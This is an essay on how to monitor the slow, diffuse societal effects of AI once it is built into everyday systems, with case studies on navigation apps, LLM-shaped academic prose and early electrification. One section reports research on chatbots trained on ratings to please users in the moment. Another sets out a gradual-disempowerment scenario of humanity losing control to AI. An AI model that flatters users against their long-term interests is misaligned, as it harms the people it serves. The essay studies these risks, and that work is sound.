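# Tracking AI's Effects on Society Once It Is Built Into Everyday Systems

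## How widely used technology drops out of view

Navigation apps are among the most common uses of artificial intelligence (AI), though few drivers would describe them that way. Google Maps uses AI models to forecast traffic and pick routes, while the driver sees a coloured line and an arrival time. According to Google's developer documentation, the models combine live and past traffic data. In 2020 Google said people drove more than a billion kilometres a day with the app, in over 220 countries and territories.

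Surveys give a rough idea of how much AI use goes unnoticed. Gallup (2025) questioned 3,975 American adults in late 2024, and 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. When Gallup asked about six common products, 99% had used at least one. The six included navigation apps, according to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025). Some of the gap surely comes from wording, since a person can know that a phone predicts traffic and still not call it AI. Awareness of AI has not made it easier to avoid. *You can stop using AI* (Vargas, 2026) reported on a British survey that found people deliberately limiting their use of AI, while most thought it had become difficult or impossible to escape.

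*Embedded AI* is AI built into another product, service or procedure, so that people use it without choosing it or knowing it is there. A route forecast inside a map is an example. The long-term effects of embedded AI on society are hard to track because people stop noticing a technology once ordinary life depends on it, a problem that predates computers. Sociologists and historians study such technology as *infrastructure*, meaning a system that other activities depend on and that its regular users take for granted while it works.

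### Eight properties of infrastructure

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, listed properties of infrastructure, and researchers still use their list. They had spent about three years studying the introduction of the Worm Community System, software for some 1,400 biologists who studied a nematode worm, and had interviewed and observed more than 100 of these biologists in 25 laboratories. Although most said they liked the system, most had not signed on to it, and many turned to the new World Wide Web instead. This gave Star and Ruhleder a practical reason to ask what makes people rely on software in their work.

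Their first property is *embeddedness*, meaning that infrastructure sits inside other structures and arrangements. A traffic forecast sits inside a map, the map inside a phone, and often the phone inside a delivery company's schedule for the day. The second is *transparency*, meaning that people can use infrastructure without assembling it afresh for each task. A driver, for example, just types an address and goes. Star (2002), in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, recalled that she took a long time to learn what computer scientists meant by "transparent", and concluded that "it really means opaque!" Infrastructure also has *reach* beyond a single event or site, as does an app with users in 220 countries and territories.

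People learn infrastructure *as part of membership* in a group. A newly hired courier learns from colleagues to follow the app's order of stops, and after a month no longer wonders where the order comes from. ChatGPT has also become ordinary to its users. Infrastructure both shapes and is shaped by *conventions of practice*. Star and Ruhleder's example is the typewriter's QWERTY layout, whose limitations passed to the computer keyboard and from there to office furniture. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Americans are using AI at work* (2026) describes an art teacher, Joyce Hatzidakis, who uses a chatbot to "clean up" her messages to parents. If most teachers in a school did the same, parents might start to read an unpolished message as a careless one, and a teacher who wrote her own would have a new convention to meet.

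*Standards* let one infrastructure plug into another. The large map companies offer routes through public programming interfaces, so another firm's software can request a route without anybody opening a map. New infrastructure also grows on an *installed base* and inherits the limits of that base, as when optical fibres run along old railway lines. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes how this affects Bengali, the official language of Bangladesh. A developer who tries to build an AI teaching tool for Bengali speakers meets one failure after another. These failures come from many earlier design decisions made without Bengali in mind, rather than from any explicit policy.

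The last and best-known property of infrastructure is that it *becomes visible upon breakdown*. When a server goes down or a bridge washes out, people discover what they had been relying on. Office workers find out how many of their tasks ran through an AI assistant when it goes offline.

Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, applies the whole list to search engines, recommender systems and language models, but adds that these systems filter and rank what they deliver. A water pipe, by contrast, carries whatever enters it. People who take a search engine for granted therefore also take for granted its selection of what to show them.

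### One person's support, another's obstacle

Star and Ruhleder describe infrastructure as a relation between a system and some people's organised practice, so nothing is infrastructure for everybody. They therefore ask *when* something is an infrastructure, rather than *what* is one. The water supply is a working part of making dinner for a cook, the job itself for a plumber, and a variable in an equation for a city planner. Similarly, the internet does not support a blind person's communication until that person has a Braille terminal.

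*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes how the interests of people who use a navigation app conflict with those of residents, parents, lorry drivers and local authorities. The app needs many users because its traffic data come from their devices. But mass use also sends through-traffic down roads that weren't planned for it, causing noise for residents, danger outside schools and repair bills for the council. The routing software can therefore affect residents who don't even own a phone.

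Records can also be infrastructure, which matters to anyone who hopes to use them to monitor effects. Star studied the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list of codes for illnesses and causes of death, which doctors and officials use on death certificates and in epidemic statistics. The version she described had codes for falling from a car or a commode but none for falling from an elephant. It had codes for addiction to heroin and even absinthe, but none for sniffing petrol, a serious problem among urban Aboriginal youth in Australia. The list is convenient for most doctors, but a researcher who used it to count petrol sniffers would have found no cases and might have concluded that none existed.

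### Why breakdown makes a poor alarm

A system can cause a good deal of harm while doing its job well, and a breakdown reveals only that it has stopped doing that job. The eighth property, that a system becomes visible when it breaks down, therefore can't be relied on to alert people when something goes badly wrong.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They requested routes from commercial services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and raised the share of vehicles following them from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. The remaining vehicles took close to the fastest route, with small random deviations to imitate drivers' imperfect knowledge. At each step the researchers measured route diversity, the number of road segments used by at least one vehicle.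 In heavy traffic, with every vehicle following the same service, route diversity fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome, depending on the service. This happened although no component had failed and each driver had a reasonable route. TomTom's fuel-saving option produced emission trends much like those of the other services, because a route that saves fuel for one car may not do so once everyone takes it.

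In these simulations, traffic gathered on highways and main arteries. These roads make up about 6% of the network, and in Florence their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% with no adoption to 36% with full adoption. People on residential streets have complained of the opposite shift, from highways to local streets, and some earlier research that Cornacchia and colleagues cite also found it. The simulations cover only three Italian cities, so finding out which pattern prevails elsewhere requires counting actual traffic.

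Google says its traffic predictions are accurate for around 97% of trips, according to HotHardware's *Google Maps Navigation Gains DeepMind AI Assistance To Supercharge Your Commutes*. Measuring this accuracy is *system monitoring*, which means checking whether a deployed AI system works as intended. *Societal monitoring* means tracking what happens to people and institutions as AI use spreads. For navigation, it would include traffic counts on streets where nobody has opened the app. A system can work almost perfectly as intended and still have almost any effect on society.

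The societal kind is difficult partly because it can develop slowly. A *slow effect* is a change that builds up over years, with no single event that marks it. For example, drivers took up navigation apps one by one, and a street that gains a few cars a week doesn't become busy on any particular day.

The other difficulty is that a change may be a *diffuse effect*, spread over so many people that it may be undetectable in any one of them. As an invented example, suppose that new routing adds one minute to a city's average commute, and that each driver's commute varies from day to day with a standard deviation of eight minutes. A driver who times *n* trips before the change and *n* trips after it can estimate the difference with a standard error of 8 × √(2/*n*) minutes. For the extra minute to equal two standard errors, *n* must be 512, so the driver would have to time roughly two working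 years of mornings before the change and two more after it, which hardly anyone will do. Yet over a million commutes a day, the extra minute adds up to more than 16,000 hours. Anyone with the pooled records could detect it far sooner, as long as weather or roadworks had not slowed the whole city at the same time.

Complaints will not reveal an effect that gives no one enough to complain about. According to an essay on AI as infrastructure in the journal IDEES, formal assessments have the same weakness, because they tend to look for harm to individuals, while the systems sort people into groups and mostly disadvantage them as groups.

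Riva would cause a breakdown deliberately, by letting people get used to an AI aid, withdrawing it, and measuring how they manage. An unplanned outage creates similar conditions by accident. This is a sensible way to find out how far people depend on a system, but it would be less useful for the residents of the busy street, because their problem comes from the system running.

### Looking at the background on purpose

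To keep infrastructure in view, researchers propose studying it deliberately, without waiting for a failure. Star and Ruhleder call this *infrastructural inversion*, a term from Bowker's 1994 work, and compare it to the switch of figure and ground in an ambiguous picture. A historian who takes this approach examines how the underlying arrangements changed instead of treating inventions or great men as the simple causes of events. One of Star and Ruhleder's examples is Yates's history of American industry, in which the file folder is a central factor in changes in management and control.

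Someone applying inversion to navigation would start from the street and ask how traffic comes to be there, whose phones supplied the data behind the forecast, which kinds of road the software distinguishes, and who pays for the resurfacing. A review of the app's features would raise few of these questions. But inversion produces no measurements by itself, and it has no natural stopping point. Larkin (2013), in *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*, points out that computers run on electricity and also regulate its supply, so each is the infrastructure of the other. Discussing an infrastructure at all is, in his phrase, "a categorical act", in which the investigator chooses what to look at and what to leave out.

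Larkin, an anthropologist, also has a more basic objection. Nearly every study in the field repeats that infrastructure is invisible until it breaks, which he calls "a partial truth" and, as a description of infrastructure in general, "flatly untenable". His evidence comes from fieldwork by other anthropologists. Residents of one Mumbai slum knew their two water pipes by diameter and by the political party that had supplied each. Rural Zanzibaris knew how much electricity every appliance they owned consumed. In Soweto, municipal engineers described residents as technological experts because they could take water meters apart, reassemble them and hack them. Governments also often want infrastructure to be seen, as when President Suharto of Indonesia launched a communications satellite by pressing a jewel on a ceremonial dagger.

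The objection weakens the slogan more than the 1996 definition, which already uses a plumber as an example. If infrastructure is a relation, its visibility should vary from person to person, and Larkin says much the same when he endorses the view that "all visibility is situated". He also describes cases in which the people who notice infrastructure and know it in detail are often those whose supply is scarce, expensive or dependent on a patron.

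A monitor should not rely on satisfied regular users to report a technology's effects. Their praise is weak evidence, as the worm biologists praised software that most of them never joined. Residents and road authorities can say more about a navigation app's side effects than its drivers can, and a developer working in Bengali knows things about language tools that an English speaker has no reason to learn. A monitor should also ask maintenance staff, who have the system in view all day. *Now You See It* (2021), a philosophical essay on urban technology, distinguishes users from maintainers to dispute the idea that failures are what teach people about infrastructure.

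Interviews with the people a technology serves badly can reveal only some of its effects. Mumbai's slum residents understood their water supply because they felt every shortage and knew which politician to press. But someone on a newly busy street can describe the traffic precisely without being able to tell which cars are following an app. A diffuse effect may leave a very large number of people each slightly worse off, with no badly served group, and interviews will not find it however well the monitor picks the interviewees.

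### The Collingridge dilemma

Noticing an effect has limited value if it is too late for anyone to do anything about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of this problem in 1980. He argued that people cannot know enough about a technology's harmful consequences early on, when they could still control it, and that by the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

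Early in a technology's adoption, its harms may not exist yet, so the early half of the dilemma is more than a lack of foresight. In the traffic simulations, navigation apps slightly increased the variety of roads in use until adoption reached somewhere between 25 and 50%, depending on the city and the service. In Rome's heavy traffic, emissions were lowest when 20% of vehicles followed Bing Maps; at high adoption they rose to as much as 9.1% above the level with no app. A city that had run a careful trial with one driver in five would have measured a real benefit and approved the service. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues more generally that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those same steps make it hard to change. By the time a navigation app causes harm, delivery firms have planned their rounds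 on its estimates, and many drivers no longer know another way.

Scholars disagree about how binding the dilemma is. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite it constantly but seldom engage with Collingridge's own answers to it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, making performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment before it becomes hard to reverse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also argues that societies can overcome the dilemma. Monitoring helps with the knowledge part of the dilemma by shortening the delay between an effect and its discovery. It doesn't make change easier, so its value depends on whether anyone has kept an alternative available.

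### What a comparison needs

To say that AI changed something, a monitor needs to know what things were like before or what they are like elsewhere. An *indicator* is a quantity measured repeatedly as a proxy for an effect of interest, and a *baseline* is a record of an indicator from before AI use became common. *Exposure* is how much a person, firm or place uses AI or is subject to its decisions. A *comparison group* is a set of people or places with less exposure, which the monitor uses to estimate what would have happened without AI.

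The simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues include all of these. Route diversity is an indicator, its value at zero adoption is the baseline, the adoption rate is the exposure, and the vehicles that find their own way are the comparison group. The researchers could also set adoption back to zero and run the same morning again, which no city can do. A road authority that didn't count cars before the apps arrived can't collect that baseline now.

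A less obvious problem is that the technology also affects the comparison group. The vehicles without an app drove on the same roads as those with one, so they met the congestion that the apps had moved around. Cornacchia and colleagues warn that this makes the difference between the groups smaller than the true effect. At full adoption, there is no comparison group left. Embedded AI in general may be close to that point. In one week of 2024, 99% of American adults used at least one AI-enabled product, so researchers tracking its effects will rarely find anyone unexposed and will mostly have to compare people with more exposure to people with less.

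## Choosing which effects to watch

AI could affect wages, friendships, exam results, court rulings and the way people write. Nobody can measure everything, so people who monitor these effects have to choose among them, and it is tempting to choose the ones for which data already exist. Researchers' tendency to study what is easy to study is called the *streetlight effect*. The New Republic illustrates it with an old joke about a drunk who looks for his lost wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped it elsewhere.

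*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much this tendency hinders genetics research. Diseases for which early research found a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases for which early efforts failed. Early success apparently kept researchers close to their existing data. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

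The easiest data to collect on AI's effects are chat logs, clicks and published English text. These data can be useful, but a monitor who starts from them will tend to find the effects they record. Software that ranks rental applications, for example, leaves no chat log, and the applicants may not know that it exists.

### From a worry to an indicator

The alternative is to start from a worry and work towards a measurement in five steps:

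1. Name the effect, narrowly enough that two people could agree on whether it had happened.
2. Say who would bear it.
3. State the route by which AI would produce it.
4. Pick a measurable sign.
5. Say, before looking at the data, what reading would count against the worry.

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, describe a method for choosing which effects to watch, using the example of a school that is considering a chatbot. Teachers and parents fear over-reliance. Evaluators restate this fear as a specific claim, that teachers and students might defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgment. They then identify behaviour that an observer can record, such as changes in how people review the chatbot's content. The method deliberately starts with the priorities of people in the school rather than with available datasets or convenient proxies.

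The third step is easy to skip, but a monitor can use the route to predict when and where an effect should appear, then check whether it does. The fifth step keeps a monitor from treating every result as confirmation. If a monitor would interpret more chatbot use by students as over-reliance and less use as lost curiosity, the worry isn't yet ready to measure.

### A worked case: do research papers sound more alike?

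Many academics worry that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are making research papers sound the same. This could mean that each author uses fewer different words, that authors share more stock phrases, or that an author's writing no longer shows traces of their native language. One of these changes can happen while another reverses, so anyone monitoring them has to pick one. Suppose they pick whether papers by different authors share more of their wording than they used to.

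The next step is to identify who the effect would harm. Readers would each get slightly duller papers, but some writers could be harmed more. Reviewers judge prose as well as findings, so when normal academic prose shifts, authors have to keep up. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) expect this burden to fall mostly on newcomers and people who write English as a second language. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) found signs of change in a less obvious group, British authors. They trained classifiers to guess authors' native language from paper abstracts, treating British and American English as separate languages. One classifier's score for recognising British English, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.565 for papers published up to 2015 to 0.235 for papers from 2023 to 2025. It mostly mistook the British authors for Americans.

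Writing can become more alike when authors ask LLMs to draft or polish their text, the models tend to produce similar wording, and the authors keep it. Experiments make this plausible. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 100 people wrote essays with or without access to an LLM, and analyses how LLMs edit essays by humans. The models used more argumentative and analytical language, and roughly twice as much emotional language, both positive and negative. When Utami and Sasano had recent LLMs rewrite abstracts, the rewriting hid the authors' native languages more than the whole change between eras had.

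LLMs can therefore make writing more uniform, but whether they have done so depends on how many authors use them and how much of the output they keep. At CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, any effect should appear in 2024 and grow as use spreads. Authors submitted papers for the 2024 conference in September 2023 and, according to Kosch and colleagues, were the first CHI authors who could have used LLMs.

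Kosch and colleagues analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 CHI proceedings between 1982 and 2026. By one standard measure, vocabulary was 18.9% more varied in 2024–2026 than in 2021–2023. That measure describes variety within each paper, so it could rise even if all the papers drew on the same wide vocabulary. To compare papers with each other, the researchers calculated what share of the distinct four-word phrases in a sample appeared in at least two papers. This share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, never exceeding 0.41%. It was between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025 and returned to 0.39% in 2026.

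The researchers had to correct this measure twice. When a sample contains more papers, a larger share of its phrases appears in at least two of them. An early version held the amount of text constant but let the number of papers fall from 31 in early years to 9 in recent ones, which created a false decline. The final version used 25 papers a year, each cut to the same length. The researchers then discovered that the most-shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's permission notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 sampled papers.

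A popular shortcut for tracking academics' use of LLMs is to count words that LLMs overuse. "Delve" rose from 0.07 occurrences per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, probably because authors learned to delete the word rather than because they stopped using LLMs. That would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to fail once people act on it. "Underscore", which was mocked less, rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years.

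For the fifth step, a monitor could have written down in 2023 that phrase sharing should start rising in 2024 and keep rising, and that any other pattern would count against the worry. The rise began in 2021, three editions too early, and had vanished by 2026, when LLM use was probably at its most widespread. The results for native-language detection are similar. The accuracy of Utami and Sasano's better classifier fell from 0.728 for papers up to 2015 to 0.633 for 2023–2025, but most of the fall came before LLMs, as machine translation improved. The later decline was not statistically significant, but with only 400 abstracts per era, they could easily have missed a further drop of five percentage points.

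The evidence so far suggests that LLMs have not made CHI papers share more wording. But it covers only exact phrases from one conference, and papers could still be converging in their ideas or structure.

Reading ease, a score calculated from the length of words and sentences, changed much more. It fell by 5.0 points between 2025 and 2026 alone, compared with 2.9 points between 1982 and 2020. This decline also began before LLMs, around the time CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit, and Kosch and colleagues conclude that LLMs sped it up. Someone measuring only uniformity would have missed it, which is a good reason to track a few general indicators as well as those chosen for a particular worry.

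### Effects that satisfied users do not report

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of individual answers. This favours answers that please a user now, whether or not they serve that user well over the following year. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) call this narrow focus *alignment myopia*. They weigh the immediate value of AI against possible long-term harms in four areas of life: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. For example, a chatbot that relieves somebody's loneliness this evening may, over many months, make them less tolerant of friends who disagree or need something in return, and they might still rate the chatbot highly throughout.

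Denton and colleagues draw a lesson from recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for people. Platforms first optimised these systems for clicks. When clicks turned out to be a poor guide to people's longer-term interests, platforms optimised for retention and sustained engagement instead. But people also return to things they are addicted to. Companies have plenty of data on satisfaction and retention, but neither is a safe indicator of well-being.

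Some of the evidence for the long-term harms comes from experiments, while the rest consists of warnings from scholars. Some effects also depend on the user. Denton and colleagues cite research in which AI companions improved the long-term well-being of people who already had moderate social networks. Their list is best treated as a set of concerns to assess using the five steps.

Loss of professional skill is one of the better-supported effects. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and Passi, 2026) reports on a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. AI improved their performance but eroded their expertise, and effects that were "asymptomatic" at first developed into lasting harms, including skill atrophy.

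Medical specialists who use AI may become worse at judging cases by themselves because they get less practice. This would harm patients mainly when the software was wrong or unavailable. Results obtained with AI cannot reveal the decline, because the AI compensates for the lost skill. Researchers therefore have to measure how specialists perform on cases they handle without AI, as one study of colonoscopy did. If unaided performance held steady for several years after a hospital adopted AI, that would be evidence against the decline.

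### What official monitoring leaves out

Government guidance might seem an obvious source of indicators. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field in March 2026, under the number NIST AI 800-4. For this document, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. They give total attendance as over 250, although the figures for the individual workshops add up to 216. Reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

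- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
- **Operational:** does it maintain consistent service?
- **Human factors:** is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- **Security:** is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

Rao and colleagues identified two gaps related to large-scale impacts. Organisations lack agreed metrics for AI's benefits to people, and incident logs do not capture large-scale effects. On the second gap, they quote other researchers who ask how an incident report could capture diffuse harm, which is spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". Tracking effects is also harder with open-weight models, because anyone can download and run one without its developer seeing what they do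 with it.

To keep the task manageable, NIST considered only ways to measure an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. It left out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI. That is a reasonable limit for a document about system monitoring, but it makes the sixth category difficult to assess, because it is hard to know whether a system promotes human flourishing without measuring how people are doing. The workshop participants recognized the danger of measuring the wrong things, and named the streetlight effect and Goodhart's law as major challenges.

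More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, academics and government safety institutes, worked on a shared list of priorities for AI safety research around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They noticed a similar gap, judging that current research greatly under-emphasises assessing AI's effects on society because such work has to look ahead and deal with whole systems. They also cited an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. These people do not appear in records of chatbot use, but AI may well affect them through employers, schools or governments.

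Even a monitor concerned mainly with harm needs the missing metrics for benefits. Suppose it tracks 40 possible harms, none of which AI has affected, and flags any that worsens by an amount expected by chance one time in 20. It should expect two false alarms per round on average, and it will have no data on improvements to compare them with. A government deciding whether to restrict a system also needs to know what benefits people would lose.

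The same indicator reading often reflects a benefit to one person and a loss to another. When a classifier can no longer identify an abstract as written by a Japanese author, academic English may have lost some variety, but the author may have gained a fairer hearing from reviewers. The indicator can't show which effect matters more, so a monitor should report both.

### Measuring a gradual loss of human influence

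In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. If AI takes over most of the work, firms and states will depend less on people, and strikes, boycotts and votes will lose some of their power. People might grow richer for a while, which could hide their loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues think that, in the worst case, the process could end in human extinction.

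Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for three areas. In the economy, they would track labour's share of gross domestic product, with AI's share as a separate category, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI. The political metrics include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and policymaking, and how well democratic mechanisms still work. A basic difficulty, they acknowledge, is that many of these societal systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people.

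AI's share of GDP is meant to show economic power moving from people to machines. But national accounts divide income mainly between labour and capital, and AI itself receives no income. Payments for AI go to the companies that sell it, which pass the money on as wages, profits and payments to suppliers. When a bank builds AI into its own loan decisions, the accounts don't separate the AI's contribution from that of the staff and buildings.

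A deeper problem with measuring spending on AI is that cheap AI would look unimportant. If a firm that pays its clerks $1 million a year replaces them with software costing $10,000, the AI does all of their work for 1% of what they earned, and the remainder appears as higher profits or lower prices. AI's share of spending could therefore stay small where it had replaced people most completely. Labour's share, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, is a better indicator. It measures how much of the economy's income goes to people for their work, though it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and it doesn't show who makes the decisions.

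The complexity of legislation is meant to indicate whether people can understand the law. Statutes can become longer and denser without AI, so a monitor would need a long record of the earlier trend. A simply worded law can also be hard to understand in practice. A law that told an agency to award benefits "according to the approved model" would be short and easy to read, but no citizen could work out from it what they were owed. A more direct test would ask a sample of people, without AI help, what recent laws require in particular cases. This would cost more than running a formula over the text, but steady scores would be evidence against the worry that people are becoming less able to understand the law.

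Counting human-made content has a similar weakness, because people and AIs often produce work together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises the possibility that such teams will outcompete people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well. A count based on the author's name would record all of that work as human-made.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the scenario itself. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the decline, so society gradually reaches catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters more recently demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička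 also expects countries to diverge because their laws, labour protections and political systems differ.

The objection is a good argument against any forecast of a smooth, worldwide decline, but it offers limited reassurance. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The weavers could also see the looms that threatened their living, whereas a diffuse effect gives people much less to organise against.

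The objection complicates the fifth step for a monitor. If labour's share of income holds up, AI may never have threatened it, or unions and governments may have responded in time. These explanations support opposite policies, because in the second case removing the protections would allow the harm. The monitor should therefore also track the response in each country by counting strikes over AI, contract clauses that limit AI, and new laws.

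### Candidate effects and their indicators

| Effect | Possible indicator | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers share more of their wording | Share of four-word phrases found in at least two papers | Sensitive to sample size and publishers' standard text; misses shared ideas |
| Authors' native languages no longer show | Accuracy of a classifier that guesses native language | Researchers infer the authors' languages from names and workplaces; small samples |
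| Professionals lose skill | Performance on cases handled without AI | Needs regular unaided work and a record from before adoption |
| Human relationships weaken | Repeated surveys or diaries from the same people | Expensive at scale; hard to separate AI from the rest of life |
| The economy depends less on human work | Labour's share of GDP | Also changes for other reasons; doesn't show who makes decisions |
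| AI gains economic power | AI's share of GDP | No such category in national accounts; cheap AI looks unimportant |
| People cannot understand the law | Tests of comprehension without AI help | Costly; results depend on which laws and people the monitor samples |

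## Recording what things were like before: the example of electricity

A hospital that tests its specialists without AI for the first time in late 2026 will learn how well they perform, but not whether they used to do better, because nobody tested them before they had the software.

A single old average is a weak baseline. Researchers need measurements from several dates, because a change may have started before AI arrived, as the decline in the readability of research papers did. They also need the exact questions, definitions and conditions, so that others can repeat the measurement, and a note of who was left out. They need to know how many people already used the technology, because if half of the "before" group did, the later change will look too small. Individual records are worth keeping alongside the averages, because later researchers will want comparisons that nobody thought of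 at the time.

Asking people afterwards is a poor substitute for recording what they do at the time. *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey, 2008) describes studies in which people estimated from memory how they usually spent a week. Their activities added up to between 187 and 250 hours, but a week has only 168. Those people were describing their current lives, and it is harder for someone in 2026 to remember how they wrote letters or looked things up in 2021.

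The electrification of the United States is a useful case because officials began counting fairly early, repeated their counts for decades, and still missed important effects.

### Counting power stations

Thomas Edison opened the United States' first commercial central power station in New York in 1882. The first complete census of such stations covered the year to June 1902, when there were already 3,620. An 1890 attempt produced figures so fragmentary that the Census Bureau's *Central Electric Light and Power Stations* (1910) left them out. The country therefore has no full count for the industry's first twenty years.

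For the second census, covering 1907, the Bureau reused the 1902 form so that the results would be comparable. Its agents worked from lists drawn from postmasters and directories, with instructions to look for stations not listed. They found 4,714 stations, 30% more than in 1902. Output had grown by 134%, to 5.9 billion kilowatt-hours.

The Bureau acknowledged that it had left out "isolated plants", the generators that factories, hotels and other businesses ran for their own use. It estimated that there had been 50,000 of them in 1902. For 1907 it assumed that their number had grown as fast as that of central stations, which gave 65,000, and warned that the true number might be higher or lower.

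These private generators supplied the current for 64% of factories' electric motor capacity in 1909, according to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. Anyone who judged industrial electrification by power stations' sales would have missed most of it. Companies that run open-weight AI models on their own servers are just as easy to miss today.

Street railways also complicated the count, because 330 railway companies were selling electricity by 1907 and many kept one set of accounts for the trams and the electricity. The Census Bureau noted that this was making its separate figures for central stations less representative. It also stopped reporting when each station had started operating, because stations changed hands so often that agents frequently couldn't find out the date. In ten years, it may be just as hard to find out when an office first turned on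 an AI feature.

The statistics on factory power contain a *series break*, a change in how an indicator is measured that means earlier and later values can't be compared. Atack and Bateman's table has two totals for 1899, 10.99 million horsepower and 9.81 million. Statisticians had probably changed which establishments they included and calculated the 1899 total both ways, which is good practice. Growth from 1899 to 1904 is 19% from the higher total and 33% from the lower one, so a careless reader could get the trend badly wrong.

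### Why factories waited decades for the benefit

In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, the economic historian David (1990) used electrification to explain why productivity growth remained poor while computers were spreading through American business. He argued that factories had gone through a similar wait for productivity gains after they began to install electric motors.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factories had to change. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and all the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. Early buyers of electric motors mostly used them to turn the same shafts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

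Manufacturers then moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines, and later to *unit drive*, in which every machine had its own motor. Unit drive let them arrange machines in the order the work was done and run overhead cranes where the shafts had been.

Fuel savings were a minor part of the gain. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive systems "even if they required several times the power". Someone tracking only coal consumption would have missed most of the benefit.

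*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow adoption of electricity largely to the old buildings. It didn't pay to scrap a steam-powered plant that still worked, and adding electric motors to it brought only some of the advantages. Electricity from regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914–1917. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms could build new single-storey factories around unit drive, and the walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support shafts.

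The output indexes below come from Devine, as do the electric shares, except that for 1919, which is David and Wright's.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | None | 100 | 100 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | About 78% | 322 | 75 |

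Between 1899 and 1919, electricity went from a marginal source of factory power to the main one. Output per hour worked grew by about 1.2% a year, down from 1.9% over the previous two decades, and output per unit of capital fell by 30%. Someone who tracked productivity only over those twenty years would have reported that electricity had almost no effect on it, and might even have concluded that electric motors slowed its growth. Over the next ten years, output per hour grew by 5.6% a year.

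David and Wright use a broader measure, *total factor productivity*, which compares output with labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

Electricity was probably not the only common cause. David calculated that growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. He and Wright later attributed much of it to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, hourly industrial wages relative to prices rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier, and employers began to choose and keep workers more carefully. Anyone monitoring electricity's effects would need good records of horsepower, but those records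 alone can't separate these causes.

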